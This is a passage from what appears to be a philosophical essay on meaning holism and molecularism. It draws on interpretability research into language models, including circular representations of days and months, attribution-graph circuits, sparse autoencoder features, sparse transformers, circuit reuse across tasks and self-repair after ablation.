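Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use these circles to complete prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. At the word for the day, they changed the activation's position on the circle to that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. For example, if they moved "Monday" to Friday's position, the answer should change from Wednesday to Sunday. In early layers, this pushed the output towards the new answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation did. The two coordinates that give the position on the circle therefore carry nearly all the information the model uses about which day the question mentions.

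A model can have the circles without being able to do the task. GPT-2 got only 8 of the questions about days right and 10 of those about months, about as many as it would get by guessing.

Engels and colleagues changed the model's representation of one day into that of another and tested an inference about that day. They did not alter "Monday" and then check what the model inferred about Tuesday, and we can't predict the result from the circle alone. The days might share a format without depending on one another, just as houses on a street share a numbering system but rebuilding one doesn't change the next.

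Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, provide some evidence of a common format. They took tens of thousands of web page excerpts that ended in the name of a day, and replaced that day with each of the other six in turn. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the preceding text mostly moved all seven positions together and preserved their arrangement. Subtracting this common movement reduced the typical scatter of positions for a single day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. But the days moved because the preceding text changed, not because one of the days did, so this is not evidence that the meaning of one day depends on the others.

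Gupta and colleagues also examined the gaps between the days. Engels and colleagues had found that "Monday" lies slightly closer to Sunday after "very early on" and slightly closer to Tuesday after "very late on", as if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta and colleagues found that mentioning a clock time shifts a day by at most 6.3 degrees along the circle, although neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and that irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shift it about as much. Moving the representation of a day halfway to its neighbour changed the hour at which the model predicted a train would leave by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. The model apparently treats the circle as seven separate states with nothing meaningful between them. An atomist could say that each state has its meaning independently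 of the others, and a local holist could say that each gets its meaning from its place in the order.

### Where the circle comes from

A circle is a natural way to represent words whose similarity depends only on how far apart they are. Suppose consecutive months lie 30 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1. The dot product, a standard measure of similarity, is then cos(30k°) for two months that are k months apart. It is 0.87 for neighbouring months, 0 for months three apart and −1 for months six apart, whichever month we start from.

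Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show that text has this kind of regularity. To a good approximation, the probability that months i and j occur near each other is

P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(d),

where P(i) and P(j) are the probabilities of the individual months and C depends only on the interval d between them. They prove that a simple word embedding model, which learns only from such co-occurrences, will then place the months on a loop whose largest component is a circle. Embeddings trained on Wikipedia fit the prediction well, and so do the activations of large language models.

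This supports the local holist less than it seems to, because the position of each month need not come from its relations to the other months. Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence between two months from the Wikipedia statistics, and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in a circle in the right order. (They left out "May", which is also a common verb.) The information came from seasonal words: "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

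The order of the months can therefore come entirely from words outside the group. A graded local holist might respond by adding "ski" and "beach" to the cluster, but many words are slightly seasonal, so the cluster would soon become large. Her better response is that the deletion shows which texts can produce the arrangement, whereas her claim is about what the meanings depend on once a speaker or model has them. Jackman draws a similar distinction between a meaning and its explanation. The deletion also involved only word embeddings, and a language model trained without sentences that mention two months might behave differently.

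The same mathematics produces regular arrangements of words that hardly anyone would call a local holism. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, prove that if the co-occurrences in a family of words have a symmetry, the embeddings have a corresponding structure. Two cases are the circle of months and the sphere on which large language models represent celestial objects. Few people think that the meaning of one star's name depends on the names of the others, so a regular arrangement is weak evidence of mutual dependence.

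### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. If the model had instead moved six places round the circle of months, the months would at least have taken part together in an inference.

They established this by patching between the question about August and ordinary sums. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from a question about months into a sum with different numbers, the model gave the total for the months, or that total plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never gave a month. Questions with the same answer produced different numbers if their totals differed, as with totals of 3 and 15, which both lead to March. Patching in the other direction also worked. The activation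 from "6+8=" made the model answer "February" to an unrelated question about months.

Some of the model's mistakes come from the conversion. It gives the wrong answer when asked which month is twenty months after October, where the correct total is 30. Patching still recovered the correct total for 63% of the month questions it got wrong.

These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who intervened where the question names the day or month. The addition happens later, in the 18th layer at the end of the question, where Feucht and colleagues could not find the circle. The circle reappears for the answer in layers 22 to 25. It seems to record the month in the question and the month in the answer, while a mechanism the model also uses for ordinary sums does the calculation in between.

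The months between August and February play no part in this calculation, so we would expect the model to give the same answer if someone altered its representation of November. Feucht and colleagues did not test this. Using an adding mechanism for a question about dates is a clear case of shared machinery, though someone who accepts the bridging premise might conclude from it that "August" depends on "eight". A person could know that August is a summer month in France, and when her August holiday begins, without knowing that it is the eighth month. To show that "August" depends on "eight" in the model, one would have to alter the model's representation of "eight" and find that inferences about things like seasons and holidays changed as well.

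### From Dallas to Austin

Dates are unusual because their order is so regular. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku handles a wider range of concepts, using a method introduced in its companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. The researchers train a replacement model that imitates the original but has features in place of MLP neurons. For Haiku, they used 30 million features. For a given prompt, they keep the original model's attention patterns fixed and add a correction wherever the imitation is inaccurate. They then draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature affects the others and the output. Finally, they remove the parts of the graph that contribute little and group features with related meanings by hand.

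Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for "capital" activate features that promote the name of some capital. Together with the Texas features, these promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly, without going through the Texas features.

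The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those that promote naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features that promote naming a capital but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Some substitutes that were not American states also worked, but they needed a stronger intervention.

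This is good evidence that the model has a representation of Texas that it can combine with a request for a capital. But the inference from "Dallas" to "Texas" looks like a clear case of a belief about the world. Somebody who thinks Dallas is in Oklahoma is wrong about Dallas, and a molecularist would say she means the same city as everyone else. A global holist would count the inference toward the meaning of "Dallas", along with every other inference. So the circuit shows how the model retrieves a fact, and both sides can accept that.

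The study's experiments on opposites are closer to the molecularist's examples, because the connection between "small" and "large" plausibly helps fix what both words mean. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, though only 10 appeared in all three simplified graphs. When they replaced the features for the size aspect of "small" with features for the heat aspect of "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, it gave a synonym of "small", although this required about four times the normal strength.

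The model evidently represents the word and the request separately. But changing "small" to "hot" is again a test of an inference about the altered concept. To find out whether "large" depends on "small", one would have to change "small" in the same way and then ask, for example, whether a large sofa will fit through a narrow door. The connection between the two words is also hard to see in the graph, because the features for opposites seem to act by changing attention patterns, which the method holds fixed.

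Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They present the successes as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and accept that the published cases are a biased sample. The method may fail most often where the computation is spread over many weak connections, in which case the successes would make the model look more local than it is. Removing the parts of a graph that contribute little has a similar effect, since a global holist expects a vast number of small contributions, and these are removed first.

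### How many features a concept has

Most of this research depends on a method for dividing activations into features. The best known is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Engels and colleagues describe it as follows. Let x be an activation vector with d dimensions. The autoencoder computes the strengths of m features, where m is usually much larger than d:

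f = ReLU(Ex),

where E is a matrix it learns and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then rebuilds the activation as Df, where each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training looks for the values of E and D that minimise

‖x − Df‖² + λ × (number of active features),

averaged over many activations. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x, and the second penalises using many features at once. (In practice, researchers replace the count with something smoother, because training needs gradients.)

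A feature found in this way can track one thing very well. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responds to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, but only weakly to similar bridges. When the researchers amplified the feature and someone asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's, the model named the bridge. This shows that the feature affects the model's answers, but it hardly shows that the meaning of "calorie" depends on the concept of the bridge.

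Despite such examples, a dictionary is unlikely to contain one feature for each meaning, because training penalizes active features. Suppose that the activation for "Monday" is the sum w + m, where w is common to all seven days and m is distinctive of Monday. A dictionary with separate features for w and m can rebuild this activation exactly, but needs two active features. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.2. A dictionary with one feature for w and another for the whole of w + m can rebuild it exactly with only one active feature, for a penalty of 0.1. Training therefore favors the second dictionary, in which the "day of the week" feature is active for the other six days but not for Monday.

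Researchers call this absorption because the narrow feature takes over part of the general feature's function. In feature splitting, a general feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower features in a larger one. The table uses an invented example to show how both could happen as a dictionary grows.

| Features for days in the dictionary | Active for "Monday" | Active for "Friday" |
|---|---|---|
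| "day of the week" | "day of the week" | "day of the week" |
| "day of the week", "Monday" | "Monday" | "day of the week" |
| One for each day | "Monday" | "Friday" |

Beckmann and Queloz cite splitting and absorption among the reasons researchers still debate whether sparse autoencoders find a model's genuine features, though they add that others have proposed remedies. Leask and colleagues (2025) showed that some features in larger dictionaries contained information that smaller dictionaries missed, while others broke down into combinations of features like those in a smaller dictionary. For example, a feature for Einstein broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. So neither the small dictionary nor the large one gives a complete list of basic units.

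This makes it risky to use features as the points of a dependence graph. In the second row of the table, ablating the "day of the week" feature would harm the model's use of "Friday" but not "Monday". A researcher might conclude that "Friday" depends on the general concept and "Monday" doesn't, although the model treats the two days alike. In the third row, no general feature is left to ablate. The number and sizes of the clusters could also change with m, which the researcher chooses.

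The circles raise the same problem in another form. A sparse autoencoder generally needs two active features to rebuild a point on a circle from two perpendicular directions. Engels and colleagues argue that it will instead tend to learn many directions around the circle, so that each point needs only one active feature. One structure then appears in the dictionary as many features. They recovered the circles by grouping features with similar directions, which suggests that the right unit may sometimes be a group of features rather than a single one. But only a few of the 1,000 groups they examined in GPT-2 were as easy to interpret as the days and months, and they could not say whether such structures are rare or their method missed them.

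None of this shows that a model lacks stable representations of particular concepts. Feucht and colleagues searched directly for the part of the activation that, when copied into another question, made the model use a different month, rather than choosing units from a dictionary. This method leaves the researcher fewer choices about the size of a unit, but the unit still depends on which questions the researcher asks.

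### Networks trained to be sparse

A more drastic way to avoid these problems is to train a model with fewer connections from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few places.

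They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed accuracy with everything outside it held at its average activity. The circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well overall.

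The circuit for closing a string has nine connections. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. Ablating the circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely harmed performance, so the circuit is necessary as well as sufficient.

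This is a stronger test of locality than ablating parts one at a time, which could miss many small outside effects that add up. Gao and colleagues removed all the outside variation at once, and the model still did the task. If someone could do the same for the inferences that involve "sell", keeping only the parts of the model that handle "buy" and "lend", the result would be direct evidence about whether the rest of the vocabulary, taken together, matters less than the cluster.

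A quotation mark, however, doesn't mean anything in the way that "sell" does. Another task comes a little closer to involving word meaning. The model has to follow a variable called "current" with either ".add" or "+=", depending on whether an earlier line made it a set or a string. One could say that the earlier line fixes what "current" means in the program, and that the model then draws an inference from that. The model first copies the variable's name to the place where the program defines it, then uses the name to retrieve the type. But nobody tested whether changing what the model does with sets would alter what it does with strings.

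Making a model sparser gives smaller circuits, but it also makes the model worse at predicting text if its total size stays the same. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits easy to interpret. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

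The constraint also makes these circuits weaker evidence about ordinary models. It probably causes the network to divide into small circuits, so finding them tells us little about models trained without it. The sparse models show that a network can do certain tasks with small, separate circuits, but the ordinary models in the comparison did the same tasks with much larger ones, even though nothing prevented small ones from forming.

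Sparse and ordinary models may still share some methods. One sparse model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause errors, and they found these errors in both the sparse model and ordinary models of similar ability. They have begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned mappings between the two at each layer, but describe those results as preliminary.

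*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up, found that the difference extends to single weights. It tested whether one can explain what an individual weight does in a sparse model of code, a sparse and an ordinary model of simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained, far more than in the ordinary ones. In an ordinary network, the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so one can find a small circuit for one task without knowing what else its parts do.

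## One component, many tasks

A component of the circuit for one task may also belong to many other circuits. Suppose a researcher finds that a model uses the same attention heads for inferences with "buy" and with "sell". This overlap might be a sign that the two meanings depend on each other, but it would be little evidence of this if the model also used those heads for "boil", or for every sentence it processes.

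### From names to colours

The best-known early circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, and according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small gets about 80% of these sentences right. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how it does so with a circuit of 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. The main steps are:

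1. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice.
2. Inhibition heads use this to add a signal to the residual stream at the end of the sentence, which marks "John" as a name to avoid.
3. Mover heads copy a name from earlier in the sentence into the prediction. Because of the signal, they mostly pass over "John" and copy "Mary".

The steps are the same for any two names, and none requires information about stores or drinks. Wang and colleagues accepted that their explanation had gaps, but the task became a standard test case.

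Critics objected that a circuit like this explains only one task. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) responded in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* by comparing the names circuit with the circuit for a task that looks quite different. They first found it again in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of the model. Then they gave this larger model a list of three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asked for the colour of one.

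For each task, they picked the most important 2% of heads. This gave 32 heads in total, and 25 of them (78%) were important for both tasks. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word ("John" or "pencil"), and mover heads copy a word from earlier in the text. Between these two steps, the names task uses inhibition heads to mark the word to avoid, while the colours task uses three other heads to bring "pencil" to the end of the question, which helps the mover heads find its colour.

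GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, although it always chose one of the three colours in the list. Its inhibition heads were active but didn't single out the wrong colours. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads, along with another that lowers the score of whatever word it reads, to focus on the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the mover heads gave less weight to the wrong colours, much as they do with "John" in the other task. This is good evidence that the heads work together in the same way in both tasks. The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had to know the right answer to choose which colours to suppress.

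Other tasks use little of this circuit. The circuit for completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later date has 18 parts. Three of them also belong to the names circuit and four to the colours circuit.

### Consistency and specificity

A component that two tasks share may belong to a procedure common to both, or the model may need it for everything. Li and Subramani designed their study to distinguish these possibilities. They tested five models from three families, with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", completing sentences with the right name, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and answering easy and hard multiple-choice questions about science.

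For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit consists of the units selected for at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units, and once with individual neurons.

A circuit is consistent if the same units keep turning up. Let Cᵢ be the set of units selected for example i, and let S be the circuit for the whole task. Consistency is the average over all examples of

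|S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|,

the share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit. If an example uses 24 components and 21 of them are in the circuit, its share is 0.875.

To measure specificity, Li and Subramani ablated each circuit and tested the model on all the tasks. Let D(A, B) be the accuracy that the model loses on task A, in percentage points, when they ablate the circuit for task B. The specificity gap for A is

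D(A, A) − the average of D(A, B) over the other five tasks.

Suppose that ablating the addition circuit lowers the model's addition score by 60 points, and ablating one of the other circuits lowers it by 58 points on average. The addition circuit then matters hardly more to addition than the other circuits do.

They used two attribution methods. Integrated gradients averages the slope at several points between the two inputs instead of using the slope at one. Relevance patching still uses a single backward pass but changes the rules for assigning credit to earlier layers. The table gives the median consistency and the average specificity gap.

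| Units | Attribution method | Consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The model thus uses largely the same components for every example of a task, but ablating them harms other tasks nearly as much as that one. The neurons in a circuit matter much more to their own task than to others, but they are only a small part of what the model uses for any one example. Li and Subramani also tried sparse autoencoder features in one model and got results similar to those for neurons. Their main findings also held when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

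They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the measure of overlap that Han and colleagues used:

J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|.

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. If two circuits have ten components each and share five, their index is 5/15, or 0.33. Merullo and colleagues' figure of 25 out of 32 is an index of 0.78.

The circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks had an average index of 0.56 at the level of components. But when Li and Subramani compared the circuits that the two methods found for the same task, the index was only 0.23. If the circuits were equal in size, two tasks would share about 72% of their components under integrated gradients, while the two methods would agree on about 37% of the components for one task. The choice of method can therefore affect a circuit more than the choice of task does.

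Some of the overlap between tasks was almost inevitable. The smallest model has 234 components, so the top 10% contains 24, and with integrated gradients nearly all of these were among the model's 26 MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 MLP blocks must share at least 22, which gives a Jaccard index of at least 0.85. This can't be the whole explanation, because the specificity gap was also close to zero in the Llama and Qwen models, whose circuits contain more attention heads than MLP blocks.

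On every task except addition, the components that two circuits shared mattered most. Ablating the components that the addition circuit did not share with another task's circuit removed 95% of the models' accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks.

### Heads that describe the task

An attention head outputs a vector, which researchers can convert into words with the same final step that turns the residual stream into a prediction. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to 17 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, giving the opposite of a word or forming a plural. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct processes "The capital city of Japan is", the outputs of some heads convert to words that describe the task, such as "cities" and "towns", while those of others convert to the answer, "Tokyo".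 Yang and colleagues call the heads whose outputs describe the task lexical task heads.

They compared prompts that describe a task with prompts that only give examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". On average, the two styles shared 73% of their lexical task heads. Related tasks also shared many of these heads, but unrelated tasks often used different ones.

The selection method produces some of this difference between tasks. A head counts as a lexical task head only if, for at least a tenth of the prompts, one of its ten highest-scoring words is on a list of words that describe the task. A head that helped with every task in the same way would be unlikely to qualify for many of them, since its output would have to match "French" for one task and "plural" for another.

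A head can nevertheless qualify for two tasks by producing a different output for each. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the output of one head in layer 16 converts to the word "cities" when the task is to name a capital and to "companies" when the task is to name the maker of a product. Yang and colleagues tested whether such differences matter by patching heads' outputs into prompts that name a country but not a task, such as "Japan:". Outputs from either style of prompt about capitals made the model more likely to give the capital, to a similar degree. Outputs of the same heads from prompts about currencies did not.

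The heads are only part of the explanation. Depending on the task, activating them recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance.

### Shared components and specialised neurons

Li and Subramani's finding that tasks share components is compatible with Han and colleagues' finding that some neurons specialise in language or in one of three kinds of reasoning, because the two studies looked at units of very different sizes. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, each MLP block contains 8,192 neurons, so two tasks can use the same block without using the same neurons. Li and Subramani's own neuron-level circuits barely overlapped, except those for the easy and hard science questions.

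Measured specificity also depends on the share of neurons selected. Li and Subramani began with the top 10% of neurons for each example, while Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% for each task. When Li and Subramani selected the top 30% instead, the specificity gap for neurons fell from 29.4 points to 18.1 with integrated gradients. This fits Han and colleagues' suggestion that less important neurons are less specialised.

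A less obvious difference between the tasks is the contrast used to find their circuits. For a science question, Li and Subramani compared the question with a copy that listed the answers in a different order, so the correct letter changed but the science stayed the same. Like Heimersheim and Nanda's prompts about Merkel and Biden, this contrast misses any part of the model that does the same thing in both runs, so it should mainly pick out the parts that match an answer to its letter. They used the same contrast for multiple-choice questions about colours. With relevance patching, the circuits for these questions overlapped substantially with those for science, as expected if both had to do with choosing a letter. Han and colleagues instead changed the facts in the prompt, such as whether Ali had won or lost, which is more likely to reveal what is distinctive about a subject.

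Larger models may also reuse heads less across tasks. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for the names task with the ten most important for the colours task in two larger versions of GPT-2. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But in GPT-2 XL, five of the ten heads for the names task did the same kind of work in the colours task, even though they were not among the ten most important there. Larger models may have several heads that can do the same job. Li and Subramani tested no model above 4 billion parameters, while the smallest model in Han and colleagues' study had 24 billion. Since the two studies differ in all these ways at once, we can't say how much each difference contributes.

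### Machinery and content

Two words can follow the same grammatical rule, such as one for forming the past tense, without the meaning of either depending on the other. They can also share general machinery in a language model without such a dependence. Mover heads can copy "Mary" in one sentence and "yellow" in another, so ablating them would probably harm both answers, but that would not show that the meaning of "yellow" depends on "Mary". Similarly, a mechanism that binds colours to objects in a list, connecting "blue" with "pencil" and "yellow" with "lighter", might also connect "angry" with "Ali".

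Merullo and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Medium completes sentences such as "The capital of France is" and found that four of the seven heads that produced the name of the capital also belonged to the circuits for names and colours. These shared heads can contribute "Paris" only because they draw on a representation of France that earlier MLP blocks have built up at the position of that word. If someone replaced that representation with one of Japan, we would expect the model to answer "Tokyo" but still to complete the sentence about John with "Mary".

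A component that belongs to every task's circuit may handle different content in each task. Li and Subramani examined an attention head in Llama-3.2-3B that belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. It directed 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems, 47% to "true" and "false" in logical expressions, and 47% to the names in sentences about people. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes which facts a shared head responds to from how its output affects later parts of the network. Either can vary between tasks, so finding the head in two circuits doesn't show whether either is the same in both.

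Units that recur within a single task may also have little to do with its content. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani ablated the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the sentences about people, and the model still gave the right name every time. Later parts of the model may have compensated, but ablating the most important features for each sentence made the right name at least 100,000 times less probable. They conclude that the recurring features represent the form of the sentence, while the features that select the name vary between sentences.

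If a model uses the same part for "buy" and "sell", the next step is to find out what the part contributes. A good way to do this is to copy its output from one sentence to another, as Yang and colleagues did. If the part represents who owns an item after a sale, changing its output should change what the model infers about ownership from both "Bob sold the bike to Ann" and "Ann bought the bike from Bob". This would be shared content, and someone who accepts the bridging premise could take it as evidence about meaning.

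A shared component still wouldn't show that "buy" and "sell" depend on each other. Both might depend on "own", in which case a dependence graph would have two arrows pointing to "own" and no cycle. A strict molecularist would accept this, while a local holist would need evidence that changing "buy" alone affects inferences with "sell". The component can also represent the task rather than the meaning of the words in the question. If a head's output means "opposite" when the task is to find the opposite of either "push" or "hot", this does not connect the meanings of those two words.

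### The global holist's reply

A global holist may object that the distinction between machinery and content assumes what she denies. If a word's meaning is its inferential role, the model needs its general machinery to draw the inferences that make up that meaning. To get from "John gave Mary a drink" to "Mary received a drink", for example, it needs some way of copying or binding names. Without that machinery, "give" would have hardly any inferential role. The holist concludes that the machinery helps to determine the meaning of every word, and that calling it mere machinery just repeats the molecularist's claim that some of what determines an inference doesn't count toward meaning.

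This shows at most that every word depends on the machinery. People need a working memory to understand any sentence, but it doesn't follow that what they mean by "sugar" depends on what they mean by "squirrel". The holist has a stronger argument if she identifies part of the machinery with a grasp of logical words such as "and" and "if", since "sugar" would then depend on other meanings. But a molecularist can accept a few logical words as prerequisites for many others, as Wright's example of the foot and the yard showed.

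She has a stronger reply in Li and Subramani's data. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks may do general work, such as adjusting information about position, and may also store knowledge. They did not examine what the blocks contribute, so the shared components could contain a good deal of content.

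A molecularist can answer that different tasks use different neurons within these blocks, and the small overlap between neuron-level circuits supports this answer. But those circuits include only neurons that were important in at least half of the examples, which made up about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical example. If meanings depended on very many small contributions that varied from sentence to sentence, this procedure would discard most of them. The circuits were also not independent. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating the neurons for one task reduced accuracy on addition and on each of the multiple-choice tasks by more than a quarter on average.

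Setting hundreds or thousands of neurons to zero might do this much harm regardless of what those neurons represent. To use the result as evidence about meaning, the holist would have to replace what the shared blocks supply for a word like "sugar" with what they supply for another word, leave everything else intact, and show that the model's inferences with "squirrel" change.

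## Many components, one behaviour

Ablating a component can do much less harm than its role would suggest. In the names circuit of GPT-2 small, three mover heads copy the right name, such as "Mary", into the prediction. With all three ablated, the model still prefers "Mary", because other heads now copy the name. This compensation, called self-repair, is a problem for anyone who measures dependence by ablation. It also matters to the argument about holism, because the model seems to keep doing the same thing with different parts.

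### What a part contributes and what its loss costs

A head's direct effect on the output is the change from removing the head while holding every other part at its previous value. Its total effect is the change when later parts can respond to the removal. Suppose a model favours "Mary" over "John" by 5.0 logits, and one head contributes 2.0 of them. The table uses invented numbers to show where the margin comes from with and without that head.

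| Source of the margin | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head itself | 2.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| A later head that copies names | 0.5 | 1.2 | +0.7 |
| A later MLP block that lowers the likeliest name | −0.8 | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| Rescaling of the final stream | 0.0 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Everything else | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | 5.0 | 4.4 | −0.6 |

The direct effect is 2.0 logits and the total effect only 0.6, because other changes restored 1.4 logits, or 70% of the loss. Someone who saw only the total effect would greatly underestimate what the head does in the intact model.

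### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention layer or MLP block with its output on other prompts, and measured the logit of the answer the model had preferred. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer also deprives later layers of information.

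In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late MLP blocks, which often lower the logit of the most likely token in the intact model, compensated by lowering it less after the ablation. At middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from MLP blocks.

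A model never loses a layer in ordinary use, so its ability to cope with losing one is puzzling. Wang and colleagues, who first described the backup heads for names, suggested that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches parts off, but DeepMind trained this model without it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks parts of a network, which would favour networks that can tolerate the damage.

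### Single heads in ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention, and prompts about facts are a narrow sample. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) instead ablated single heads in several model families, using text of the kind the models were trained on, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between heads and between tokens. It ranged from almost none to more than the head's direct effect, in which case the model did better without the head.

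Part of the compensation comes from normalisation. Before a model converts the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a number proportional to its length. A head that supports the answer usually points in much the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. Let S be the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it. If no other part responds, the change in the logit is

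(S/S′ − 1) × original logit − (S/S′) × direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% difference in scale offsets nearly two-fifths of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. It would be odd to call this a backup mechanism, since no other component has taken over the head's function.

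They also identified individual neurons behind the late MLP blocks' response. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons can account for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, whose MLP blocks have 11,008 neurons each, the most responsive neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. But the neurons that respond vary between prompts.

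Rushing and Nanda also discuss a more general explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, many parts of a model can do the same job, and each improves on the prediction left by earlier parts. Once one head has copied "Mary", later heads that could copy it do not, but if someone removes the first head, the next one copies the name instead. As evidence, they report that backup heads start copying names when given the residual stream that the mover heads normally take as input. However, later parts do not seem to compensate at all for the removal of some kinds of head, which counts against the hypothesis.

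### Spares and counterweights

More recent work has made the compensation easier to measure and cast doubt on the idea that backup components stay inactive until needed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the names circuit in GPT-2 small. Ablating the three mover heads reduced the margin in favour of the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

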